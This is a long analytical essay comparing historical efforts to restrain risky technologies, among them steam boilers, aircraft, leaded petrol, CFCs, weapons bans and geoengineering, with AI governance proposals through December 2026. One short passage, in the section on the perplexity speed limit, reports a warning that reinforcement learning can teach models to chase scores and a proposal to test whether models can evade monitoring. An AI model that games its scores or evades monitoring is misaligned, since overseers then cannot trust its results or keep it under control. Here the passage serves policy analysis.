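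Engineers' histories record at least 10,000 boiler explosions in North America between 1870 and 1910. Around 2000, boilers and other pressure vessels killed fewer than 20 people a year in the United States, although many worked at far higher pressures. Some of the improvement came from better steel and from electric motors that replaced small steam engines in factories. Still, inspection and codes have lasted for more than a century, probably because they did not require anyone to stop using steam.

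### Aircraft

The first passenger to die in an aeroplane crash was Thomas Selfridge, a US Army officer who was flying with Orville Wright in September 1908. The United States had no national air safety law until 1926, when Congress introduced pilots' licences, safety certificates for aircraft and official investigations of accidents. Much of the industry wanted the law because people who were afraid of flying would not buy tickets.

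Investigators try to find out why an aircraft crashed so that others will not crash for the same reason. In 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean less than three months apart. The Comet was the world's first jet airliner, and Britain grounded the fleet. Engineers put the body of another Comet in a tank and repeatedly pressurized its cabin with water to imitate the strain of thousands of flights. The cabin split at the corner of an opening, where repeated stretching had weakened the metal. Designers of later airliners learned to allow for this kind of fatigue.

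Certification applies such lessons before an aircraft carries passengers. A manufacturer must show that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, and that combinations of faults that could cause one will each occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose that each of two systems fails once in 100,000 hours and that an aircraft crashes only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the risk is 1 in 10 billion per hour, a tenth of the limit. But if just 1% of failures disable both systems together, the risk is about 1 in 10 million, or 100 times the limit. The bomb that fell at Goldsboro in 1961 had the same weakness, since one accident defeated two of its safety devices.

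Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. This 39-fold fall means the risk halved about every nine years. The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. The next year was worse for passengers, with a collision over Washington that killed 67 people in January and an Air India crash that killed 260 in June.

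Regulators can also become too trusting. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed its nose down. American regulators, who had left much of the certification work to Boeing, estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. They let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators grounded the fleet only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, which brought the deaths to 346. It stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

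### Spread, harm, then control

| Technology | Spread | Harm or warning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | From 1915 | Ypres, 1915 | Ban on use, 1925; ban with inspectors, 1997 |
| Landmines | From the Second World War | Civilian casualties; campaign from 1992 | Ban in force, 1999; five countries leave, 2025–26 |
| CFCs | From the 1930s | Theory, 1974; ozone hole, 1985 | Treaty, 1987; phase-out in rich countries, 1996 |
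| Leaded petrol | From 1923 | Workers' deaths, 1924; Hamilton, 1925 | US ban, 1996; last sales for cars, 2021 |
| US steamboat boilers | From 1807 | Explosions from 1816 | Weak law, 1838; stronger law, 1852 |
| Aircraft | From the 1900s | First passenger death, 1908 | US law, 1926, and many improvements since |

In nearly every case, a technology spreads, people suffer harm, and control follows. The 1899 declaration on gas came before the harm, but it failed to prevent the use of gas in the First World War. The Collingridge dilemma predicts part of this pattern, because people seldom know enough to act while action is still easy. The dilemma does not fit leaded petrol, whose danger Hamilton identified within two years of the first sales.

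Leaded petrol remained on sale for cars until 2021, 96 years after Hamilton's warning in 1925. The industry controlled most of the evidence until Patterson's work in 1965. The United States then took until 1996 to complete its ban, and the rest of the world took another 25 years. Ignorance explains little of the delay, whether it is counted as 96 years worldwide or 71 years in the United States.

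Control came sooner where the harm was sudden and the people responsible also suffered from it. A boiler explosion destroys the owner's boat, and a crash can ruin an airline, but a company that sold leaded petrol lost nothing when a child absorbed the lead. Control was also easier where people could give up the technology and keep its benefit, as they did when refrigeration continued without CFCs. Landmines are harder to give up because a government that feels threatened may believe that nothing else will do the same job.

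This learning depended on people surviving the first accidents and still being able to change the technology. Many of the harms to individuals were permanent, since nobody could restore a lost leg or undo the effect of lead on a child's brain. But society carried on, and later passengers and children benefited. If the first accident destroys a civilisation, or releases something that nobody can recall, there is no later generation of users to protect.

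The safety record then becomes almost useless as a guide. If people want no more than a 1% chance of such an accident in 50 years, the risk has to stay below about 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000, from the beginning. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, they would need about 15,000 years without an accident. Boiler inspectors didn't have this problem because they had hundreds of explosions to learn from.

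In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than the chlorine in CFCs. If industry had happened to develop bromine compounds instead, he said, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, leaving scientists hardly any time to understand the cause.

When an accident could be irreversible, people have to act on theory, as the countries that banned CFC spray cans did, or on tests that can fail safely. The Comet airliner's cabin, for example, burst in a water tank with no passengers inside. Such a test must contain whatever is being tested, and for a mirror bacterium, an escape from the laboratory could itself be the irreversible accident.

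## Comparing many cases of technologies that were restrained

Boilers, aircraft and leaded petrol have well-documented histories because people built them and got hurt. Several researchers have looked instead for technologies that people delayed, limited or gave up. They have found many, some of them potentially very valuable. But nobody knows how common restraint is, because nobody has a list of all the technologies that people have been tempted to pursue.

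### Four collections

The broadest collection is by Matthijs Maas, whose 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog includes long delays as well as permanent restraint. Its examples include Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and OGAS, a Soviet computer network that might have become an early internet. Maas has said that the working list behind the essay has about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more investigation. He also scored how strong the restraint was and how well each case would transfer to advanced AI, and called these scores subjective. Maas concludes that people have held back more often than one would expect from their interests.

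AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts only if someone had reason to expect substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would mainly affect other people. A company that drops a product for fear of lawsuits does not count. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has studied (nuclear power, geoengineering, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers) and 11 plausible cases it has not investigated, such as airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Korzekwa concludes from the three studies that social norms can outweigh large rewards, especially when enforceable rules support them, and that a few scientists can have great influence early in a technology's development.

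Vermeer compared only four technologies for RAND: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI, and because they differ in important ways. The comparison covers four characteristics:

- whether the technology poses serious risks;
- whether it has both civilian and military uses;
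- whether newcomers face high barriers;
- whether it depends on physical things that someone can control.

Vermeer considers the governance of nuclear technology and the internet mostly successful, encryption a warning, and genetic engineering a success in 1975 but a failure in 2018. The internet is an odd case to include, because the US government chose to hand it over to private organisations rather than trying to hold it back. Vermeer also rates genetic engineering as having no military use, which is possible only by treating biological weapons separately.

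Of the four cases, encryption is the most useful warning. Vermeer argues that control worked until officials, academics and companies stopped agreeing on its purpose. American export rules also led engineers to include deliberately weak encryption in some standards, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security flaws linked to this practice.

The fourth collection covers weapons. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list 44 attempts at control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They describe 26 as at least generally successful. Six failed, six collapsed or did not last, and three had partial success. The results of the three oldest are unknown. Without those three, the success rate is 63%.

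Scharre and Lamberth conclude that control depends on whether states want it and whether it is feasible. States are more willing to give up a weapon that seems horrible and adds little military advantage. Control is more feasible when the rule is simple, few countries need to agree, and each can see whether the others comply. Complete bans have usually lasted better than rules that allow some uses. For example, countries agreed to limit how submarines could attack merchant ships, but abandoned the limits in wartime because submarines could not easily follow them.

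### What the lists leave out

The 63% success rate covers only weapons that someone tried to control, so it doesn't predict what share of dangerous weapons people will control. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states usually compete without trying to limit the weapons involved. Some rows in the list overlap, and at least three concern chemical weapons. Others are bans on weapons in places such as the Moon and the seabed, where armies had little reason to put them. Some results have changed since 2022. The list counts limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals as a success, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the expiry of New START as a sign of how hard such agreements have become.

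Any estimate of how often people show restraint also depends on how many tempting technologies there were. Twenty recorded cases would mean a rate of 20% if there were a hundred such technologies, but only 2% if there were a thousand. The records are also incomplete, and if historians have found only one in five cases of restraint, the true number is 100 and the rate among a thousand technologies rises from 2% to 10%.

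Maas thinks missing records make people too pessimistic about restraint. Even when a record survives, people often assume the abandoned project would never have worked. This is a good reason to search the archives. But nobody records every ordinary invention that someone could have refused and didn't, so the count of temptations is probably too low as well.

The historical record can make people too optimistic, because nobody would be left to record the worst catastrophes, such as those caused by what Bostrom calls "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. This bias matters only for technologies that could kill nearly everyone, so it does not affect the evidence about vaccine trials or crossbows.

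Conclusions also depend on how researchers choose their cases. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, which favours striking examples. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* has the opposite bias. It discusses the printing press, the railway and the telegraph, which all spread even though some people called them the devil's work, and it compares regulating AI to regulating the wind. Starting with leaded petrol and CFCs would have turned up warnings that were right and technologies that governments withdrew. Books vary just as much in the cases they use. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that Verity Harding drew lessons for AI from the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the internet, while Waqar Zaidi studied aviation and atomic energy.

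Newer work has not solved this problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons that other researchers have drawn from nuclear history, so it adds no new technologies. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) is more systematic, but it covers only AI systems. It combines a search of a public repository of AI incidents for responses such as "scrapped" and "halted" with a survey of people who work on AI. Others could repeat the search, but a repository of incidents contains mostly systems that caused public trouble. The survey may reveal projects that ended quietly, if people remember them and will discuss them.

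### Cooling the planet

Jeffrey Heninger studied geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023). In the most discussed version, aircraft would spread fine particles in the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight into space. Heninger estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, roughly a thousand times the cost. A single large country could afford it, but no country has tried it.

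Opponents of geoengineering first discouraged papers on it and later blocked outdoor experiments. Before 2006, scientists published only one or two papers on it a year, because most of them considered the subject taboo. Then Paul Crutzen, the chemist who had warned about bromine and ozone, published an article on it, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Two groups tried to run outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023, but neither managed to. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against particular experiments. Korzekwa points out that the opposition is partly circular, because opponents object to experiments on the grounds that nobody has shown the method is safe, but nobody can show this without experiments.

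The size of the temptation is less clear than these figures suggest. Heninger puts the net benefit to a large country at around $10 billion a year, at most about 1% of the worldwide benefit. Korzekwa adds that the method would work within months or years, so governments can wait until warming does more damage. Many scientists dispute Heninger's view that the method's risks are much smaller than those of unchecked warming. One risk is that if a country used the method for decades and then stopped suddenly, much of the warming it had masked would return within years. The case is therefore good evidence that scientists and campaigners can hold back research, but weaker evidence that governments will give up something they badly want.

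This restraint may not last. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025), people increasingly present geoengineering as a possible emergency remedy, and Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* describes interest from the technology industry. But opposition has also grown. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026 many US state legislatures considered bills to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and use.

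### Infecting volunteers

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to the disease, so they need fewer people and can finish in about two months. Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) that ethical caution delayed such trials during the covid pandemic, although 38,000 people had offered to take part.

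Between 1954 and 1971, researchers at the Willowbrook School in New York ran hepatitis challenge trials on mentally disabled children. Partly in response to such abuses, Congress passed a law in 1974 creating review boards for medical research. Board members have good reason to be careful, because people blame them when a trial they approved harms someone but seldom praise them when one saves lives.

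Heninger estimates that faster challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months. This would have saved 90,000 to 110,000 lives in the United States by one estimate and about 20,000 by another. Both estimates assume that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020. But researchers would first have had to grow the virus to medical standards and find a dose that made people only mildly ill, which normally takes 12 to 18 months and at best eight. Had they started in March 2020, they would have finished in November at the earliest, when the ordinary trials were already producing results.

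Practical difficulty therefore probably caused much of this delay, and *Pandemic clinical trials* likewise mentions many technological barriers. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, recounts three major efforts to prepare and run such studies in 2020 and 2021, so institutions did not simply refuse. Ethics was a more obvious obstacle to Heninger's other scenario, in which volunteers would have skipped the preparation and met people sick with covid. That might have saved six months, but Heninger calls the estimate very speculative.

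### Guns in Japan and crossbows in Europe

Writers on restraint often cite Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers from 1603 to 1867, as a society that gave up a powerful weapon. The story comes largely from Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. Firearms reached Japan in the mid-1500s, and tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried them in the 1592 invasion of Korea. After Tokugawa Ieyasu united the country, the government ordered gunsmiths to move to one city, paid them salaries and approved almost no orders except its own. It bought 250 to 300 small guns every other year. At that rate, a century of production would have armed about one in 36 of Japan's half a million samurai.

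Maas calls this a ban. Scharre and Lamberth count it among the most successful weapons restrictions ever, but they also report that Japan never officially outlawed guns. The historian David Howell's 2009 article, "The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan", describes guns as common in the countryside, where villagers used them to hunt and to protect their crops from animals. Japan still had guns, but it was at peace for most of 250 years.

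Japan's government did limit gun production, and military firearms hardly improved. But the shogun had no strong rival at home or abroad until American warships arrived in 1853, and by the end of the century Japan had one of the world's leading armed forces. Henry VIII of England also restricted guns in 1523, limiting ownership to people with an income of at least £100 a year. Twenty years later, when England went to war with France, he allowed every male aged 16 or over to have guns.

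The medieval ban on crossbows is often cited as a weapons ban that failed completely. In 1139 a church council under Pope Innocent II condemned the use of the "murderous art of crossbowmen and archers" against Christians. By the end of the century, armies across Europe were using crossbows. Scharre and Lamberth think the most likely motive for the ban was that a commoner with little training could kill a knight with a crossbow. But the council gave no reason in its decree, and it also condemned archers, whose bows had been in use for centuries.

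The decree may not have been about warfare. H. J. Schroeder, who published a translation of the council's decrees in 1937, thought it probably referred to tournaments in which people shot arrows for wagers. If he was right, the decree was not an attempt at arms control, even though it is the most famous example of arms control failing. If it was about warfare, it shows only that moral condemnation was not enough to stop a useful weapon. Any ruler who obeyed would have faced enemies who did not, as in the competition game.

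### Restraint or lack of interest

A case counts as deliberate restraint only if someone wanted a technology that would probably have worked, could afford it, and held back because of the harm it might do. Several of Maas's examples fail this test. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. The United States cancelled its nuclear-powered aircraft in 1961 partly because a crash could have spread radiation, but also because the programme was expensive and missiles could do the same job. Project West Ford, a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, ended only after the needles had gone up in 1963, when communications satellites were already a better option.

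Weather modification is a better example. American forces seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to make roads impassable, and in 1972 the US government renounced hostile uses of the environment. Maas credits treaties with ending such programmes, but the treaty banning them came five years later. Even here, moral objections are hard to separate from doubts about whether the method was useful. The best evidence would be what officials wrote at the time, before anyone could judge the technology worthless in hindsight.

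### The cases side by side

The ratings below are rough judgments, and people who know a case well might disagree with some of them. "Easy to check" means that outsiders could fairly easily discover a breach.

| Case | Actors who had to cooperate | Easy to check? | Substitute? | Visible harm before control? | Profit or advantage from continuing | Reversible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
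| Nuclear weapons | Few states | Yes | Partly, alliances | Yes | High | Weapons, not knowledge | Spread limited |
| Nuclear power | Few companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | Strict in some countries |
| Recombinant DNA | Few laboratories | No | Safer experiments | No | Low at first | Research, perhaps not an escape | Pause held |
| Biological weapons | Several states | No | Yes, for some | Little | Doubtful | Stocks, not knowledge | Failed in the Soviet Union |
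| Inherited gene editing | Many clinics | No | Often, embryo screening | No | Growing | Not the edits | Mostly held |
| Chemical weapons | Many states | No | Yes, explosives | Yes | Low | Mostly | Mostly held |
| Landmines | Many states | No | Partly | Yes | Moderate | Slowly | Large gains, now weakening |
| CFCs | Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes | High, but also from substitutes | Slowly | Very successful |
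| Leaded petrol | Few producers | Yes | Yes, at a cost | Partly | High | Sales, not past harm | Successful after decades |
| Steam boilers | Many owners | Yes | Safer boilers | Yes | High | Yes | Much safer |
| Aircraft | Few makers | Yes | Safer designs | Yes | High | Yes | Much safer |
| Encryption | Many developers | No | No | No | High | No | Failed |
| Geoengineering | Few states | Yes | Yes, cutting emissions | No | Low for each state | Partly | Held so far |
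| Challenge trials | Few institutions | Yes | Yes, ordinary trials | Yes | Moderate | Trials, not infections | Delayed |
| Guns in Japan | One government | Yes | Yes, swords | Yes | Low in peacetime | Yes | Production limited |
| Crossbows | Many rulers | Yes | Poor | Yes | High | No | Failed |

Control worked best where people could keep most of a technology's benefits, as with CFCs, aircraft and recombinant DNA. But substitutes alone were not enough, because the makers of leaded petrol resisted change for decades.

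Being able to check on others helped too, as the competition game predicts. But states often resist inspection even when they want an agreement. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that inspections can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. This may be one reason verification is rare outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements that require it, but only two other major arms agreements since the Second World War that do.

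The number of actors had mixed effects. Having few actors made nuclear weapons easier to control, but it let a handful of companies dominate research on leaded petrol. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulation in one country can stop progress in an industry, because most innovation happens in a few cities and usually does not move elsewhere. Encryption is a counterexample, since Vermeer finds some evidence that American companies lost sales to foreign competitors.

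Visible harm often came before control, but not always. Governments had seen what nuclear weapons did to cities before they negotiated limits on the weapons, and BlueDot Impact warns that future technologies may not provide such an example in advance. Scientists held back recombinant DNA and geoengineering before seeing comparable harm. In both cases they acted early, when few people's income depended on the technology.

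Some of these cases are hard for the more pessimistic theories to explain. Ellul would have to argue that nuclear power was inefficient in Italy but efficient in France. The Collingridge dilemma fits boilers and aircraft only partly, because regulators made both much safer after they had become common. That success supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can limit a technology's harm without stopping its spread. Bostrom's emphasis on rare materials fits nuclear weapons and encryption, but not recombinant DNA, which scientists controlled for a time even though the materials were easy to get.

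None of these patterns is certain. Outsiders could easily check for breaches in ten of the 16 cases, but in only one of the three where control failed. This is only weak evidence that verification helps, because even if it made no difference, there would be about a 30% chance of finding at most one of the three failures among the ten easily checked cases. With six conditions to compare, at least one could easily look important by accident. The cases also influenced one another, and anyone who rates them already knows how they ended.

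The record also has limited relevance to AI. Maas thinks AI lacks features that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long period of development before there was anything to sell and a single institution in charge. In 2022 Maas also considered public aversion to AI absent or weak, but that no longer fits the polls. Korzekwa raises the more serious difficulty that preventing most dangerous AI systems would not be enough if a single one could endanger the whole world. The danger from nuclear power, by contrast, grows with the number of plants, so a policy that prevents most of them prevents most of the danger.

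A better study would start from a list made before the results were known, such as every project in a defence ministry's budget for a given year. Researchers could follow each project and record whether officials finished it, ran out of money, found that it didn't work or stopped it because of the harm it might do. That would provide the missing number of temptations, at least for one ministry, including forgotten projects.

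## Attempts to control AI up to December 2026

By December 2026, most serious attempts to control AI were only a few years old, so nobody yet knew how they would turn out. Several governments had passed laws about what AI companies must disclose and what people may do with AI. Limits on building more powerful systems were still only promises and proposals, though many of these now came from the people building those systems.

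### Whether anyone builds it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "for at least 6 months". The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading laboratory stopped, no government imposed a moratorium, and Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The biologists who asked for a pause in 1974 had more success, but they were giving up their own experiments, whereas few who signed the 2023 letter had a large training run to give up. Most of the money in the biologists' field also came from one agency.

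OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing AGI forever. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international body to inspect AI systems and restrict their use. But they argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail, as Antena 3 reported in *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*.

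A second public statement, in October 2025, was shorter and stricter. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Like the letter, it had no legal force.

The heads of the laboratories joined in during September 2026. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed slowing the growth of AI's capabilities in three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators almost the same access as employees, democratic countries and their companies would agree on standards and speed limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. His own company, Anthropic, committed only to the first step. He defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe, and said it did not mean halting training.

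Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With current models, he argues, an extra year or two would be very useful. His argument reflects one half of the Collingridge dilemma, that people cannot control a technology they do not yet understand. The other half is that control gets harder as a technology becomes established, and companies had much less to lose by stopping in 2023 than they do now.

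On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it sets out four layers of checks: controls on what models can do, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is not legally enforceable, and the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended without signing (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

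Two more detailed proposals appeared on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law and called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists its main parts:

- companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally;
- independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones;
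- evaluators would work inside the companies;
- companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor;
- they would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

Altman and Brockman's essay of the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, relies on agreement among laboratories instead of law. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than hand over human control, a large change from 2023. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or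 what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Like Amodei's and OpenAI's outlines, the bill has no legal force unless Congress passes it.

### A speed limit based on prediction

A limit has to be set on something measurable. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's log-perplexity score on its main test fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a model would score 0.99 by always giving the correct next piece a probability of 37%,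 and 0.76 by always giving it 47%.

Pachocki expects further surprising abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to stop at an agreed score until they can monitor AI better. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not set a first limit or a date.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on the reply, gives the figures that best support this:

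| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores. He would combine auditors inside the companies, a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next, tests of finished models, and direct tests of whether those models can evade monitoring.

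A limit on perplexity might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the leading edge, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held inside the leading companies, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

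### Whether anyone can see a company slow down

Altman and Brockman's argument for common standards resembles the game with a shared fear, in which each side will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Diario TI reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to concentrate on safety, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It also reports OpenAI's argument that a laboratory slowing down on its own cannot know whether others are slowing down too.

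Anthropic says it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model in research to make later ones more capable, though safety research is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original training date and cannot tell which research counts as safety. The post still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had mentioned a delay in its October filing to sell shares, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay. These releases are consistent with Amodei's definition of pacing, but they make the slowdown hard to see.

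Evaluators with real access could fix part of this. OpenAI and Anthropic have made the same commitment to admit them. However, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has provided fully employee-like access, because both have trade secrets to protect. States often resist arms inspections for a similar reason.

Rivalry with China makes agreement harder still. Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and wants to keep that lead as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models have stayed months behind on general tests, she writes, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up. If no lead ever feels safe, the need to get ahead first becomes a permanent reason not to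 slow down. Chinese officials and media, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), suspect that the calls for pacing are meant to hold China back, a problem the Baruch Plan also faced.

### Who gets it

The strongest control over access is on hardware. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China. It tightened the rules in 2023, then loosened them. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not the newest, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Amodei supports three bills to tighten the controls again, one of which would require sellers to track where exported chips are.

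Chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when progress came mainly from larger training runs, regulators could track it through the use of scarce computing power and electricity, and could roughly predict a new model's abilities. That advantage shrinks if smaller runs are enough. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, many with far fewer. California's law defines a "frontier" model as one trained with more than that number. Anthropic remains subject to the law if it has trained even one larger model, but much of what it sells falls below the threshold.

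American limits on chip exports to China also do little about models that already exist. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make the model work, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter a copy. In November 2026 The Record described a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, which found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap and easy to customise. The chairs wanted to bar the models from federal contract work. Access to the best American models is easier to restrict because they run on their developers' computers, but an open model some months behind may be good enough for a criminal.

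### How people use it

Most of the binding rules concern use and disclosure. In the United States these rules come from the states, because Congress has passed no general AI safety law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a bill. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" (quoted in CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

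The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares the state laws. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) explains the audit rule. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates for Europe.

| Law | Main duties | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
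| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, ban on "nudification" apps | No AI that makes fake nude images of real people or child sexual abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |
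| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, records and human oversight for AI in areas such as hiring | Postponed to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products |

The American laws mostly make companies write down their plans and report accidents. None of the three gives a state agency the routine power to approve a model before release, the way aviation regulators approve aircraft. Mowshowitz also doubts that written plans reveal much, because Anthropic produced one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one. Amodei no longer thinks disclosure is enough. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his June 2026 plan for compulsory outside testing and an agency that could block or withdraw models, with the Federal Aviation Administration as its example.

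The EU's ban on nudification apps is narrower and firmer. It forbids a specific product that people wanted and some companies sold. It followed visible harm and an outcry in January 2026 over sexualised pictures of real people that users had made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. The postponed duties cover less dramatic harms, such as a program that unfairly rejects job applicants, and would have imposed costs on many more companies.

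### Whether anyone can withdraw it

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but its customers may object. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought the model back for paying customers within days. It finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Once people have copied an open-weight model, however, its developer can only stop distributing it and hope they delete their copies.

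Dependence on AI makes it hard to stop using it, even where stopping is possible. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions the previous month. Engineers who still knew the system could take over, but they would work much more slowly, and taking over gets harder as fewer of them practise. The House chairs warned that removing Chinese models from American companies later would take years.

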